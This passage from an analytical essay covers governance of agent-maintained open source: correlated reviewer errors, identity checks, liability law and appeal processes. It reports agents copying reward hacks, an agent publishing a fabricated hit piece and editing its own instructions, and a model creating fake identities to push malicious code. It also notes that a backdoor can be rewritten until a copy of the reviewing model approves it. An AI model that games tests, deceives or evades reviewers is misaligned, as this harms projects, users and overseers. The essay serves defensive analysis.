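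A reviewing agent should therefore form a first opinion from the change and the test results before it sees the author's explanation. This goes against the usual practice in most open source projects, where contributors are expected to explain their changes. The explanation is still useful to the person who makes the final decision.

### How cheating spreads between agents

The danger discussed so far comes from one agent with a bad plan. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether ordinary agents pick up cheating from one another's work. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass a test, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Making the faulty test pass anyway counted as cheating. The 17 experiments involved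 20,111 agents, and about four fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed each teammate's code from the previous round, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The label made a large difference. In a later experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, and 68% still did so when the record added that auditors had overturned the decision.

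Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, against 2% of the rest. The spread depended heavily on the problem, and on one problem no agent copied the cheat. It also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions another 2026 study in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so it would be rash to conclude that one company's agents are more honest.

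In one of the experiments, which resembled code review, an agent read each submission before the others saw it and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. It ran on the same model as the agents that were cheating, so sharing a model didn't stop it from recognizing the cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated, even though the cheat was nearly always marked as rejected. On a public project, rejected pull requests usually stay visible, so an agent looking for a way to do something will find them along with the accepted ones. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying.

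The cheats in these experiments were blatant and the rules described them, so the reviewer's near-perfect score is weak evidence that it could find a backdoor spread over several files. The tasks were short puzzles, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The agents also had an unusually strong reason to copy, because no honest solution could pass the tests, whereas most tests in most real projects are correct.

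The effect of acceptance probably does carry over. A project whose agents merge anything that passes the automated tests is itself labelling that code "accepted", and every later agent will read it as an example. Vaid proposes accepting code only after it has passed additional tests that the agents can't see. Objections are also much more useful before a merge than after it. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

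### Why five reviewers can miss the same flaw

Suppose five agents review every change to the encryption library, any of them can block it, and each one misses a dangerous flaw 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss the flaw is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Now suppose that half the time they all reach the same verdict, perhaps because they run on the same model or read the same misleading comment. The rest of the time they judge independently. Then:

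P(all five miss) = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.05

That is one case in 20, or 5,000 times as many. Adding reviewers hardly helps, as the table shows.

| Reviewers | Always independent | Same verdict 1% of the time | Same verdict half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 92 | 1 in 18 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 990 | 1 in 20 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 |

Even if the reviewers share a verdict only 1% of the time, five of them together miss about a hundred times as many flaws as the simple calculation suggests. A person whose mistakes are unrelated to the agents' can be fairly careless and still help a lot. Someone who misses 30% of flaws, three times as many as each agent, would cut the failure rate in the last column from 5% to 1.5% (0.05 × 0.3). This works only if that person reads the code instead of approving it because the five agents did.

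The calculation also assumes that flaws occur by chance, but an attacker introduces them deliberately. Anyone who can use the same model as the reviewers can keep rewriting a backdoor until a private copy of the model approves it, then submit that version, which all five reviewers would probably miss.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company overlapped more, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. Neither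 study measured code review, and both predate the agents of late 2026. The 60% figure can't replace the "half the time" in the example, because it leaves out questions that only one of the two models got wrong.

In a newer investigation by AISI, Järviniemi and colleagues asked models from Anthropic and OpenAI whether the maintainer was a real person. Every model gave some reasons that didn't hold up, and all of these bad reasons favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If several reviewers lean in one direction, a majority vote among them will lean that way too.

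In the library case, even five reviewers running on five unrelated models would have missed the pumps if all of them had tested only the code.

### Different models, different jobs

Running reviewers on different models should help catch flaws that one model is especially likely to miss. It would also produce more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly blocks 5% of good changes, five independent reviewers will block about 23% of them (1 − 0.95⁵), and somebody has to sort those out. The operators would also have to tell one another which models they use and when they switch. Otherwise, five companies could each choose the same popular model and wrongly believe their reviews were independent.

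A cheaper option is to give the reviewers different jobs. One agent could look for security flaws while another looked for people who depend on whatever the change removes. The second agent would have helped the hospital more than four extra models. Giving the reviewers different jobs wouldn't protect against planted instructions that work on the model whatever its job.

### Human approval for sensitive changes

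A person can't read everything that agents produce, but might be able to read what matters most. Say the library gets 200 changes a week, and 10 of them affect encryption, the build process or features that users rely on. If each change takes an hour to review, one person could review those 10 in ten hours a week, while reviewing all 200 would take five people working full time.

The hard part is choosing the 10. If an agent sorts the changes, an attacker only has to make a dangerous one look routine. A fixed rule based on which files a change touches is harder to manipulate, but the xz attacker hid part of the backdoor in files that looked like test data, which many such rules would exempt. It seems safer for the rule to cover every change by default and exempt only specific kinds, such as spelling corrections in the documentation.

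Human approval also depends on the condition of the person giving it. AISI's case turned out well because an alert outsider had already raised the alarm and the maintainer was willing to say no. Collin was tired, alone and under pressure from accounts that may have been fake. Requiring two people to approve sensitive changes, at least one of them from outside the organisations that run the agents, would make such pressure less effective. Few volunteer projects could do this unless the companies that use the code paid for the second person's time.

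### Checking what gets released

Some checks don't depend on anyone's judgement. A build is reproducible if everyone who compiles the same source code gets the same program, down to the last bit. Several organisations can then build a release separately and compare the results. If one copy differs, someone may have tampered with it. An agent can do this work as well as a person, and because the comparison is exact, it doesn't matter whether the agents share a model. The main drawback is the amount of tedious engineering needed to remove things like timestamps, which make each build slightly different.

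In the xz case, though, a reproducible build would have reproduced the backdoor. The package that Jia Tan released contained a build instruction that wasn't in the project's public code repository, and the distributions built from the package. Comparing the package with the repository, or building directly from the repository, would have been more useful. But the comparison shows only whether the released program matches the public code. In the library case, the agents removed the old protocol in the public code, so the change would have passed.

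### Verified identities and limits on new accounts

Both attackers relied on invented people, so one possible defense is to require proof of identity. *Mythos Created Fake Identities to Push Malicious Code*, a commentary on the AISI case, argues that an account's age and support from other accounts are poor evidence of who someone is, and that a login tied to a verified identity is better. Verification would have made Kumar, Ens and the agent's second reviewer much harder to create. It might not have stopped Jia Tan if a government was behind the name and could supply identity documents. It also doesn't prevent a real person from handing a verified account to an agent. Schemes that identify agents themselves would have to address that problem separately.

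A strict verification rule would mostly burden honest people. Many open source contributors use pseudonyms, some because their employers or governments would object to their work. A project could ask for verification only from people who can merge or release code, and let anyone propose a change. Approvals from unverified accounts could stay visible without counting towards a merge, which would have made the fake reviewer in AISI's case largely pointless.

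Limits on new accounts are simpler to introduce. A project might cap their open pull requests, as Jaeger does, or ignore their votes for the first six months. These limits would slow down an agent like the one in July, whose accounts were new. They would not have stopped Jia Tan, who waited more than two years, and an operator can easily leave a hundred accounts to mature. They would also delay a newcomer with an urgent security fix.

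The same commentary recommends watching for many new identities that gather in support of a single contested request. This is a sensible warning sign, and it matches what happened to Collin. But hospital technicians whose pumps had just gone offline would also create a burst of new accounts, all demanding that the project reverse one change. A person should read those messages before any filter closes them.

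## Who answers for a change that an agent made?

The attacker behind the xz backdoor is still unidentified. In February 2026 an AI agent publicly attacked a volunteer maintainer who had rejected its code, and the person who ran it came forward only anonymously.

### The matplotlib case

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) describes closing a pull request from MJ Rathbun, an account used by an agent built on OpenClaw. The project requires a person who understands the code to take responsibility for each change. The pull request implemented a possible speed improvement that Shambaugh had found himself. Describing and measuring it took him longer than writing the code would have, but the project wanted to give newcomers an easy task to learn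 from. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they wouldn't have merged the code anyway.

The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and included invented details. The post appeared eight hours into 59 hours of round-the-clock activity. The agent also posted an apology during that period, but the attack stayed online. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, usually where people had followed a link straight to its post.

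Shambaugh asked everyone who ran an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. The owner could prove ownership without giving a name by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts.

The operator contacted Shambaugh about six days after the attack and, by his account, described the agent as an experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on an isolated machine and switched between models from several companies, so none of those companies could see everything it did. Most of the operator's messages to it were very short, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. When the agent reported the complaints, the operator told it to act more professionally.

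The file that defined the agent's personality included instructions not to stand down and to champion free speech. The operator didn't know when those lines had appeared, since the agent could edit the file itself.

Nobody can verify this account. Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and asked GitHub to keep the agent's account as a public record. The agent then became inactive on GitHub.

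### What accountability needs

The news site Ars Technica published an article about the attack with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh considers this an example of accountability working, because readers knew whom to blame and the site had a reputation to lose. The table compares the two cases.

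| What accountability needs | Ars Technica | The agent's operator |
|---|---|---|
| A party that people can trace | A named publication and reporter | An anonymous person who came forward by choice |
| A duty to explain | A public statement within days | A voluntary account after six days, which nobody can verify |
| Someone entitled to judge | The site's editors, with its readers watching | Nobody with authority over the operator |
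| A consequence | A retraction and a loss of trust | The end of an agent that is easy to replace |

The maintainers could judge the code, and GitHub could have suspended the account, but neither could do much to the person responsible without knowing who it was.

An operator can require an agent to ask before publishing anything, and can switch it off. This operator had told the agent not to ask, and left it running for six days after the attack. A comment from the agent's account argued that the operator was less responsible than an employer would be, because an employer can retrain or dismiss someone while an operator can only add a line to the instructions. Shambaugh doesn't put much weight on this comment, and the argument is weak because it ignores the operator's other controls.

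### Who could have prevented the harm?

The matplotlib agent had one operator, but in the invented library case responsibility is spread over many more parties. Suppose the hospital bought its server from a supplier whose product includes the library, and a foundation handles the library's legal affairs. The table traces the removal of the old protocol, starting with the bank's agent and ending with the hospital.

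| Party | What it knew | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| The bank | What task and permissions it had given its agent | Had an employee read any proposal to remove a feature |
| The other four operators | That their agents' approvals would count | Told their agents to look for people who still used the old protocol |
| The model developers | How their models generally behave | Trained them to consider who depends on what a change removes |
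| The human maintainers | That a release could go out unread | Kept the release keys |
| The code host | Which accounts acted, and when | Kept the records and suspended abusive accounts |
| The foundation | The project's rules and some of its users | Required a notice period |
| The supplier | Which hospitals had its server | Tested the update with old pumps and held it back |

The bank could have stopped the change most easily, but it knew nothing about the pumps. The supplier had the best chance of knowing about them, and it could have protected its customers even after everyone else had failed. This is a good reason to make the supplier compensate an injured patient first, but it doesn't justify excusing everyone else, because the supplier had no part in the decision.

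The hospital knew its pumps better than anyone, but it had no reason to connect them with a change in an encryption library. The code host had the most complete records, but it would have to judge millions of changes to prevent a case like this, and that would give one company power over every project it hosts.

A model developer usually knows least about a particular change, but it may be better placed to foresee harm that comes from a general tendency of the model. If its tests show that the model often attacks outsiders, as AISI's tests of Mythos 5 did, the developer knows of a danger that an ordinary operator may not.

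### What contributors sign

Many open source projects already ask contributors to sign something. The Linux project introduced the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO) in 2004, after a company claimed that Linux contained its code. Contributors certify that they wrote the change, or that it came from a source whose licence allows them to submit it. They also accept that the project will keep a public record of the contribution. They sign by adding a "Signed-off-by" line with a name and an email address.

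A contributor licence agreement (CLA) is a contract that usually gives the foundation or company behind a project permission to use the contributor's copyrights and patents. An employer can often sign one for its staff.

An agent can type the sign-off line, but it can't own a copyright, make a binding promise or pay damages for breaking one. The Linux kernel's guidance on coding assistants therefore forbids agents from adding the line and requires the person submitting the change to sign. An operator could instead sign once for everything its agents submit. That would identify a responsible party, but if nobody who worked for the operator had looked at a change, the operator would be certifying the origin of code it knew nothing about.

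Neither document would help the hospital much. Both concern the right to contribute code, and neither guarantees that the code is safe. Open source licences usually disclaim liability for harm. The hospital would know from the bank's signature whom to contact, but the signature wouldn't entitle it to compensation.

### Tying agents to people

Alan Chan and co-authors propose a more general system in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025). One part, identity binding, links an agent or its actions to a legally responsible person or company. Another gives each agent its own identifier, so that people can tell agents apart and look up information about each one. Certification would add evidence about how an agent behaves or what it can do.

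On a code-hosting site, an operator could prove its identity to a trusted service and receive a credential, which its agent would use to sign every pull request. The project could then check that a real operator is responsible for the request without learning the operator's name. If the agent caused serious harm, the service would reveal the name under rules that everyone knew in advance.

The credential would need to belong to the operator, because an identifier from a model developer would not have stayed with MJ Rathbun when it switched models. Shambaugh also points out that no central company can shut down agents like this one, which run free software on personal computers.

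NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a project on identifying agents and controlling what they may do. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes the draft as covering agents with access to an organisation's own systems. NIST has started with an easier setting than open source, because a company can refuse to let an unidentified agent into its payroll system, while an open source project receives changes from strangers and often can't tell whether a stranger is an agent.

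The main weakness of any identity scheme for agents is that an operator who wants to avoid responsibility can leave out the credential and present the agent as a person. Projects could catch this only by checking every contributor, which would end pseudonymous contribution. They could instead require the credential only from agents that merge or release code, as with verified accounts.

A project can hold contributors accountable to some extent without knowing their legal names. The Linux kernel's rules, for example, allow a pseudonym in the sign-off line if it is a known identity. Someone who has built a reputation under a pseudonym has something to lose, even if no court could find them. This works less well for an operator with a thousand accounts, who can abandon one and keep using the rest.

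A service that stores real names also creates risks for honest people. Hackers could steal the list, and a government could demand the name of someone who works on tools for avoiding censorship. Shambaugh wants rules that make agents' owners traceable, but he withheld clues about this operator's location because he didn't want to start a witch hunt. A sealed identity record that only a court or an independent body could open seems a reasonable compromise for operators whose agents have those powers.

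### The EU's rules for open source stewards

Traceability helps an injured person only if the law gives them a claim. Two new EU laws deal with harm from software, and neither takes full effect until after 5 December 2026.

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for software and connected devices sold in the EU. It creates a category, the "open-source software steward", for organisations that support open source projects without selling the software. OpenSSF, a security group within the Linux Foundation, quotes the Act's definition in *OSS and the CRA* (2025). A steward is a legal person that gives sustained support to specific open source software intended for commercial use and ensures that it remains viable. OpenSSF suggests that it might itself be the steward of Sigstore, a project for signing software.

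A steward must have a written security policy and cooperate with the authorities. If it takes part in development, it must also report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. It can't be fined for breaking these rules, while a manufacturer can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours |
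| 11 December 2027 | Most other duties, including the article that sets out stewards' obligations |

The EU Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover people who contribute code to projects they aren't responsible for. The European Commission explained this limit in non-binding guidance in July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the guidance treats a project as the responsibility of whoever publishes it and has primary control over its development and releases.

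An operator whose agent only files pull requests is probably just a contributor. If five operators' agents decide what to merge and release, those operators look more like the responsible parties. No court has tested this reading. A loose group of companies is not a legal person, so it couldn't be a steward unless one company took on the role or the group set up an organisation.

The act would do little about the harm in the library case because it concerns cybersecurity, and removing a weak protocol improves security even if it disconnects a pump. Two of the requirements for manufacturers would still help customers like the hospital. If a product installs security updates automatically, users must normally be able to postpone them temporarily. Manufacturers must also give users a way to reach them that isn't limited to automated tools. But the act excludes medical devices, which have their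 own EU rules. If the hospital's server counts as one, neither requirement applies to it.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It defines software as a product. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless.

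EU countries have to write the directive into their own laws, and many are late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished, twelve with draft laws and twelve without drafts. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December. Injured people in such countries may at first have to rely on the old rules.

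Free and open source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it as part of a commercial activity. The exemption protects volunteers, but not a company that builds their code into a product. If the hospital's supplier sells a server that includes the free library, the supplier is liable for defects in the library too.

Suppose a pump stops while it is offline, a nurse notices too late and a patient is injured. The patient could sue the supplier if it sold the server after the directive took effect. The patient would have to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. A court could order the supplier to hand over evidence. It could also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity made proof excessively difficult and the patient had shown that the defect or link was likely. The supplier couldn't reduce its liability to the patient by blaming the hospital for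 failing to test the update.

The supplier and the patient could dispute whether the server was defective. The supplier could say that removing a weak protocol made the server safer. The patient could reply that people are entitled to expect a server for pump readings to keep working with pumps. The directive gives the patient some support because it requires courts to consider the products that people can be expected to use with the server.

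The directive doesn't cover the nurses' extra hours, because it only compensates people for death, injury, and damage to private property or data. If the nurses worked 300 extra hours at €40 an hour, the hospital would need another legal basis for recovering the €12,000.

The patient might also sue the companies that supplied the agents. The directive's introduction, reproduced in Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung*, treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) adds that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people, but not for money that the agent loses. However, the patient would need to show that an agent was itself defective, which would be hard when every agent had done what its operator asked.

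The five operators might not be liable under the directive. If the library is exempt, they don't count as its manufacturers, even though their agents made the decision. The supplier would pay the patient and could recover money from the operators only under a contract or other national law. The supplier would then have a strong reason to test updates before passing them on, but the operators would have little reason to change how their agents review code.

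In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability to help with claims of that other kind, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law in October 2026, while centre-right members answered that the AI Act was enough. The Act allows fines, but it doesn't give an injured patient a right to compensation.

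### Liability in the United States

US liability for this kind of harm comes mainly from state law. The usual claim is negligence, which means that someone caused harm by failing to take reasonable care. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that because AI systems have no intentions for a court to examine, courts should hold the people and companies behind them to objective standards such as reasonable care.

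In the matplotlib case, that would make the operator's denial less important. A court could ask whether it was reasonable to let an agent with those instructions publish posts about real people without anyone reading them first. Shambaugh would still need to know whom to sue.

The hospital might also be unable to use the stricter rules of product liability, because US courts disagree about when software counts as a product. In most states, it would struggle to recover a purely financial loss, such as overtime pay, from a careless stranger, though an injured patient would have a better chance of winning damages.

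The five operators might each argue that their own approval made no difference. They would be wrong if the library's rules required all five approvals, because any one of them could have stopped the change. But if only three approvals were needed, each operator would be right, because the other four would still have been enough.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of US law that many courts follow, discusses a similar case. Three people carelessly lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain, and it rolls over the edge. Moving it took the weight of at least two of them. The Restatement treats all three as causes of the damage, even though the car would still have fallen if any one of them had not leaned on it. By the same reasoning, all five operators caused the hospital's problem.

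Fault would be harder to prove. Each operator could say that its agent had tested the code and followed the project's rules. The patient could answer that the danger was foreseeable, since the IETF had warned of it in its 2021 advice on old versions of TLS, and that a reasonable operator would have told its agent to check for such systems. The patient's argument seems better, but no US court has decided a similar case about agents.

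### Joint liability, a steward or a fund

The law could deal with such groups more directly in at least three ways. To compare them, suppose that a release like the one in the library case has a 10% chance of causing €500,000 of harm, which makes the expected harm €50,000. A check for people who still use the old protocol would cost €20,000 and prevent the harm, so somebody ought to pay for it.

Under joint and several liability, the patient could collect the full €500,000 from any one of the five operators. That operator could then ask the other four for €100,000 each, if they split the cost equally. If one of the five went bankrupt, the remaining four would pay €125,000 each. The patient would get the money either way and wouldn't have to work out which agent did what.

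The effect on the operators' behaviour is less certain. Each expects to bear €10,000, a fifth of the €50,000, so no operator would pay for the €20,000 check by itself. They would all gain by splitting the bill at €4,000 each, but someone would have to organise that. Joint liability could also drive out small participants, because a volunteer whose agent approved one change could owe the whole €500,000. Projects might then be controlled by the few companies that could afford the risk.

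A responsible steward would solve the problem of who organises the check. If a single foundation had to answer for every release, it would bear the full €50,000 of expected harm and would gain by spending €20,000 to avoid it. The hospital would also know whom to contact. The foundation would need the power to block a release, and enough money or insurance to pay a claim. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't require stewards to have either. The operators would probably have to pay for the insurance, which could make the foundation reluctant to block changes they wanted.

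A compensation fund would pay injured people regardless of who was at fault. The United States has compensated people for vaccine injuries this way since 1988, using a tax on each dose. The European Union's product directive allows member states to use such funds, preferably without taxpayers' money, when nobody is liable or the liable companies have gone bankrupt. A fund with its own rules could also cover the hospital's €12,000 in overtime, which the directive leaves out.

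However, a fund gives operators little reason to be careful if they all contribute the same amount. It could charge more to operators whose agents had caused harm, as car insurers do with drivers, but it would need reliable records of which agents had approved which changes. It would also need people to check claims, since agents could produce false ones as easily as they produce false security reports.

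These options work better together. A project could name a steward before it gives any agent the right to merge, and require the operators to fund the steward's insurance. The operators could be jointly liable for anything above the insured amount, with a low limit for volunteers. A fund could cover cases where nobody can trace the cause. No one has tried this arrangement for software that agents maintain, and the insurance might be too expensive for small projects.

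Under either joint liability or a fund, the hospital or its patients would receive money months or years later. A steward with control of the releases could also restore the old protocol while the nurses were still going from bed to bed.

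## How would disputes between agents, maintainers and users be settled?

The hospital wants the old protocol restored today, but the browser maker may object that restoring it would expose millions of people to a known weakness. Even a steward who controls the releases would need a fair way to decide between them, and the right way depends on what they disagree about.

They may disagree about technical merit, such as whether the old protocol was weak enough to justify removing it, or about procedure, such as whether the agents gave the notice that the project's rules required. They may also agree on both but still disagree about harm to outsiders, because a sound change that followed every rule left nurses walking from bed to bed. Tests can help settle disputes about merit, and logs can help settle disputes about procedure, but neither can settle how much trouble outsiders should have to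 put up with for everyone else's benefit.

### Appeals at the IETF

The IETF's appeals procedure, set out in *Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996), allows anyone to challenge a working group's decision, including people who took no part in the group. The same process applies whether they argue that the group didn't properly consider their views or that it made a technical mistake serious enough to endanger its work.

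If the pump engineer loses the argument over the old protocol and wants to appeal, the engineer must first talk to the working group's chairs. The appeal can then go to the area director, the member of the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG) who oversees that field, then to the whole IESG, and finally to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB). If the IESG broke the rules, the IAB can annul its decision and restore the previous situation, but can't make a new decision in its place. People who think the rules themselves are unfair can appeal to the trustees of the Internet Society. Sullivan (2026), in *This Review is for Everyone*, recalls a case that someone wanted to take to the trustees but that didn't meet the conditions.

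The engineer has two months to appeal after the decision becomes public. The people who judge the appeal only have to answer within a "reasonable" time. Bradner explains that the rules deliberately set no maximum, to leave room for real agreement. A hospital that first learned of a decision a year later, when a pump failed, could no longer appeal.

In February 2026 the IAB (2026) set out what an appeal must contain: the decision in question, the grounds for the appeal and the remedy sought. The appeal has to be in English and in plain text or a similar format, and the board must be able to process it without following outside links. The IAB won't process "egregiously verbose" appeals. If it refuses an appeal, it records the reason publicly, and the person has at least 14 days to file again. These rules save the board time, but they are harder to meet for a technician who has never filed an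 appeal and doesn't write English well than for an agent, which can meet them in seconds. BTW Media's *RFC 2026 and the rights of an objector* points out that a newcomer also has to work out which message counts as the decision and which chair to contact.

The procedure offers no compensation for harm, and the IESG (2025) refuses to process any appeal that contains a legal claim. If a hospital mentioned negligence in its appeal, the IESG would refuse to process any of it, including the technical part, and would tell the hospital to write to the IETF's legal address.

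### Fourteen months over one draft

A recent appeal shows how the steps work when neither side gives way. In April 2025 the chairs of the TLS working group declared consensus to adopt a draft, meaning the group would start work on it. The draft lets TLS set up encryption keys using only ML-KEM, a method designed to resist quantum computers. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein wanted ML-KEM used only together with an older method, so that a recorded conversation would stay secret if either failed. In *Complaint to IAB regarding a declaration of consensus*, Bernstein (2026) argues that the group never resolved the objections, and accuses the IETF's leaders of forcing through a document that the NSA wanted.

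Bernstein complained to the chairs and then, in June, to the area directors. One of them, Paul Wouters, declined to process the complaint because it contained a passage refusing the IETF's usual rights over contributions. In October the IESG rejected an appeal against that refusal. It found in *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025) that Wouters had been entitled to stop processing the complaint, and told Bernstein to file again within 14 days. On the same day the IESG published its new requirements for appeals. Bernstein filed again five days later, and Wouters refused the new version because of its format. Bernstein says he could find no announcement of the requirements made before he filed.

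At the end of October, the IESG (2025) asked Wouters to answer the underlying question of whether the chairs had been right to declare rough consensus. Wouters sided with the chairs within a day. The IAB denied the last appeal on 30 June 2026, more than 14 months after the chairs' decision.

Readers then argued about what the ruling meant, and the IAB issued a clarification, which Wouters (2026) quotes in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*. According to the clarification, the board had found that Wouters' first description of the adoption call was inaccurate. It had not found that he acted in bad faith, that the chairs exceeded their discretion, or that consensus was missing.

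Bernstein caused some of the delay himself. His filings challenged the IETF's standard terms, and one was more than 50 pages long. But he waited over six months for a formal ruling on his main question from anyone above the chairs, and that ruling came from Wouters, the official whose conduct he was also disputing. Wouters took no part when the IESG considered the appeals, which makes it odder that the IESG sent the central question back to him. In another of Bernstein's appeals, the IAB (2025) saw nothing wrong with officials discussing appeals in private.

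Work on the draft continued throughout. A last call ended without consensus in December 2025. In the next, Bernstein counted 22 statements against publication and 21 in favour. After a third last call, in July 2026, the chairs declared rough consensus. Ivezic (2026), in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call*, reports that they put support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and people with proven expertise. They declined to publish how they reached this figure, even when a European Commission official asked. Ivezic thinks the result is defensible, since some software already supports ML-KEM alone and other standards bodies build on IETF documents, but he faults the chairs for giving a fraction that nobody can check.

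An appeal at the IETF doesn't automatically pause the disputed action. This does limited damage when the dispute is over a draft, because nobody has to adopt the result, but the agents in the library case had already installed theirs. BTW Media's *The appeal that takes longer than the implementation* argues that a body can take its time over a final ruling if it can quickly order temporary protection.

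### Arbitration over domain names

Disputes over domain names move much faster. Suppose a fraudster registers a name that resembles the pump maker's brand and uses it to sell fake spare parts. Under the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP), which ICANN adopted in 1999, the pump maker can complain to an approved arbitration provider, such as the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency. It has to prove three things:

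- The domain name is identical or confusingly similar to a trademark in which the pump maker has rights.
- The person who registered the name has no right to it or legitimate interest in it.
- That person registered the name in bad faith and is using it in bad faith.

The pump maker can complain at any time. The registrar, the company that sold the name, locks it so that the fraudster can't transfer it during the case. The website stays online, so the lock does little damage if the complaint is wrong. The fraudster has 20 days to reply, and a panel of one or three people normally has 14 days from its appointment to decide, usually without a hearing. The panel can cancel the name or transfer it to the pump maker, but can't award money. The registrar waits ten business days before carrying out the decision. If the fraudster files a lawsuit in an agreed court during that time, the registrar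 takes no action until the lawsuit is over.

WIPO received 6,192 domain name cases in 2023 and 6,168 in 2024, including some under similar national policies. A complaint there about up to five names costs $1,500 with a single panellist, far less than most lawsuits.

Critics say the system favours trademark owners, who win more than 90% of the cases that panels decide. The win rate alone is weak evidence of bias, because many of those cases are blatant and many of the accused never reply. The stronger criticism is that the complainant chooses the provider, which gives providers a reason to please complainants. In *Fair.com?* (2001), the law professor Michael Geist found that complainants won 83% of cases before a single panellist, whom the provider picks, but 60% before panels of three, where the parties have more say in who is picked. People with a good defence may be more willing to pay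 for a larger panel, which could explain part of the gap. A panel can declare that a trademark owner brought a case in bad faith, but it can't fine the owner for it.

### Reviewing ICANN's own decisions

The Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP) settles disputes between trademark owners and holders of domain names. People harmed by something ICANN did or failed to do can use its Independent Review Process if they think it broke its bylaws. Three outside panellists hear the case. Interim rules from 2018 gave people 120 days to file after learning of the harm, and at most 12 months from ICANN's action. An emergency panellist can order a pause in the disputed action, and the bylaws have made final decisions binding since 2016. But the panel mostly judges whether ICANN followed its own rules, and the winner may get only a fresh decision.

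In 2012 two organisations applied to run the .africa domain. ICANN rejected one of them, DotConnectAfrica, on the advice of governments, and in October 2013 DotConnectAfrica asked for a review. While the case was open, ICANN signed a contract with the rival, ZA Central Registry, and in May 2014 the review panel told ICANN to stop proceeding with the rival's application. In July 2015 the panel ruled for DotConnectAfrica on procedural grounds, and ICANN reopened its application. The application failed again because it lacked enough support from African governments, and .africa went to ZA Central Registry in 2017. DotConnectAfrica also sued ICANN in California, where a judge ruled against it in 2019, partly because DotConnectAfrica had told the review panel that it had no right to go to court.

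The dispute over .web took longer. In 2016 a company called Nu Dotco won it at auction for $135 million, with money from Verisign, which runs .com. The runner-up, Afilias, claimed that the two had broken the rules by hiding their deal, and asked for a review in November 2018. In May 2021 the review panel found that ICANN had broken its bylaws by moving towards a contract without deciding whether the claim was true. The panel left that question to ICANN's board, which rejected the claim in April 2023. Altanovo, which had taken over the claim, then started a second review, and nearly seven years after the auction nobody could register a .web name.

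A long pause kept .web from going to a rival bidder before Afilias's dispute was decided, but it also delayed people who wanted a .web name. Pausing a security release could do much more harm, so what the pause covers matters as much as how long it lasts.

### Who carries out a ruling?

Domain name arbitration works mainly because of contracts. ICANN accredits registrars on condition that they follow the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP), and each registrar puts the policy into its customers' contracts, so a fraudster who buys a name has already agreed to it. If a panel rules against the fraudster, the registrar changes the record, and nobody has to find the fraudster or persuade them to cooperate. If the registrar refuses, ICANN can end its accreditation.

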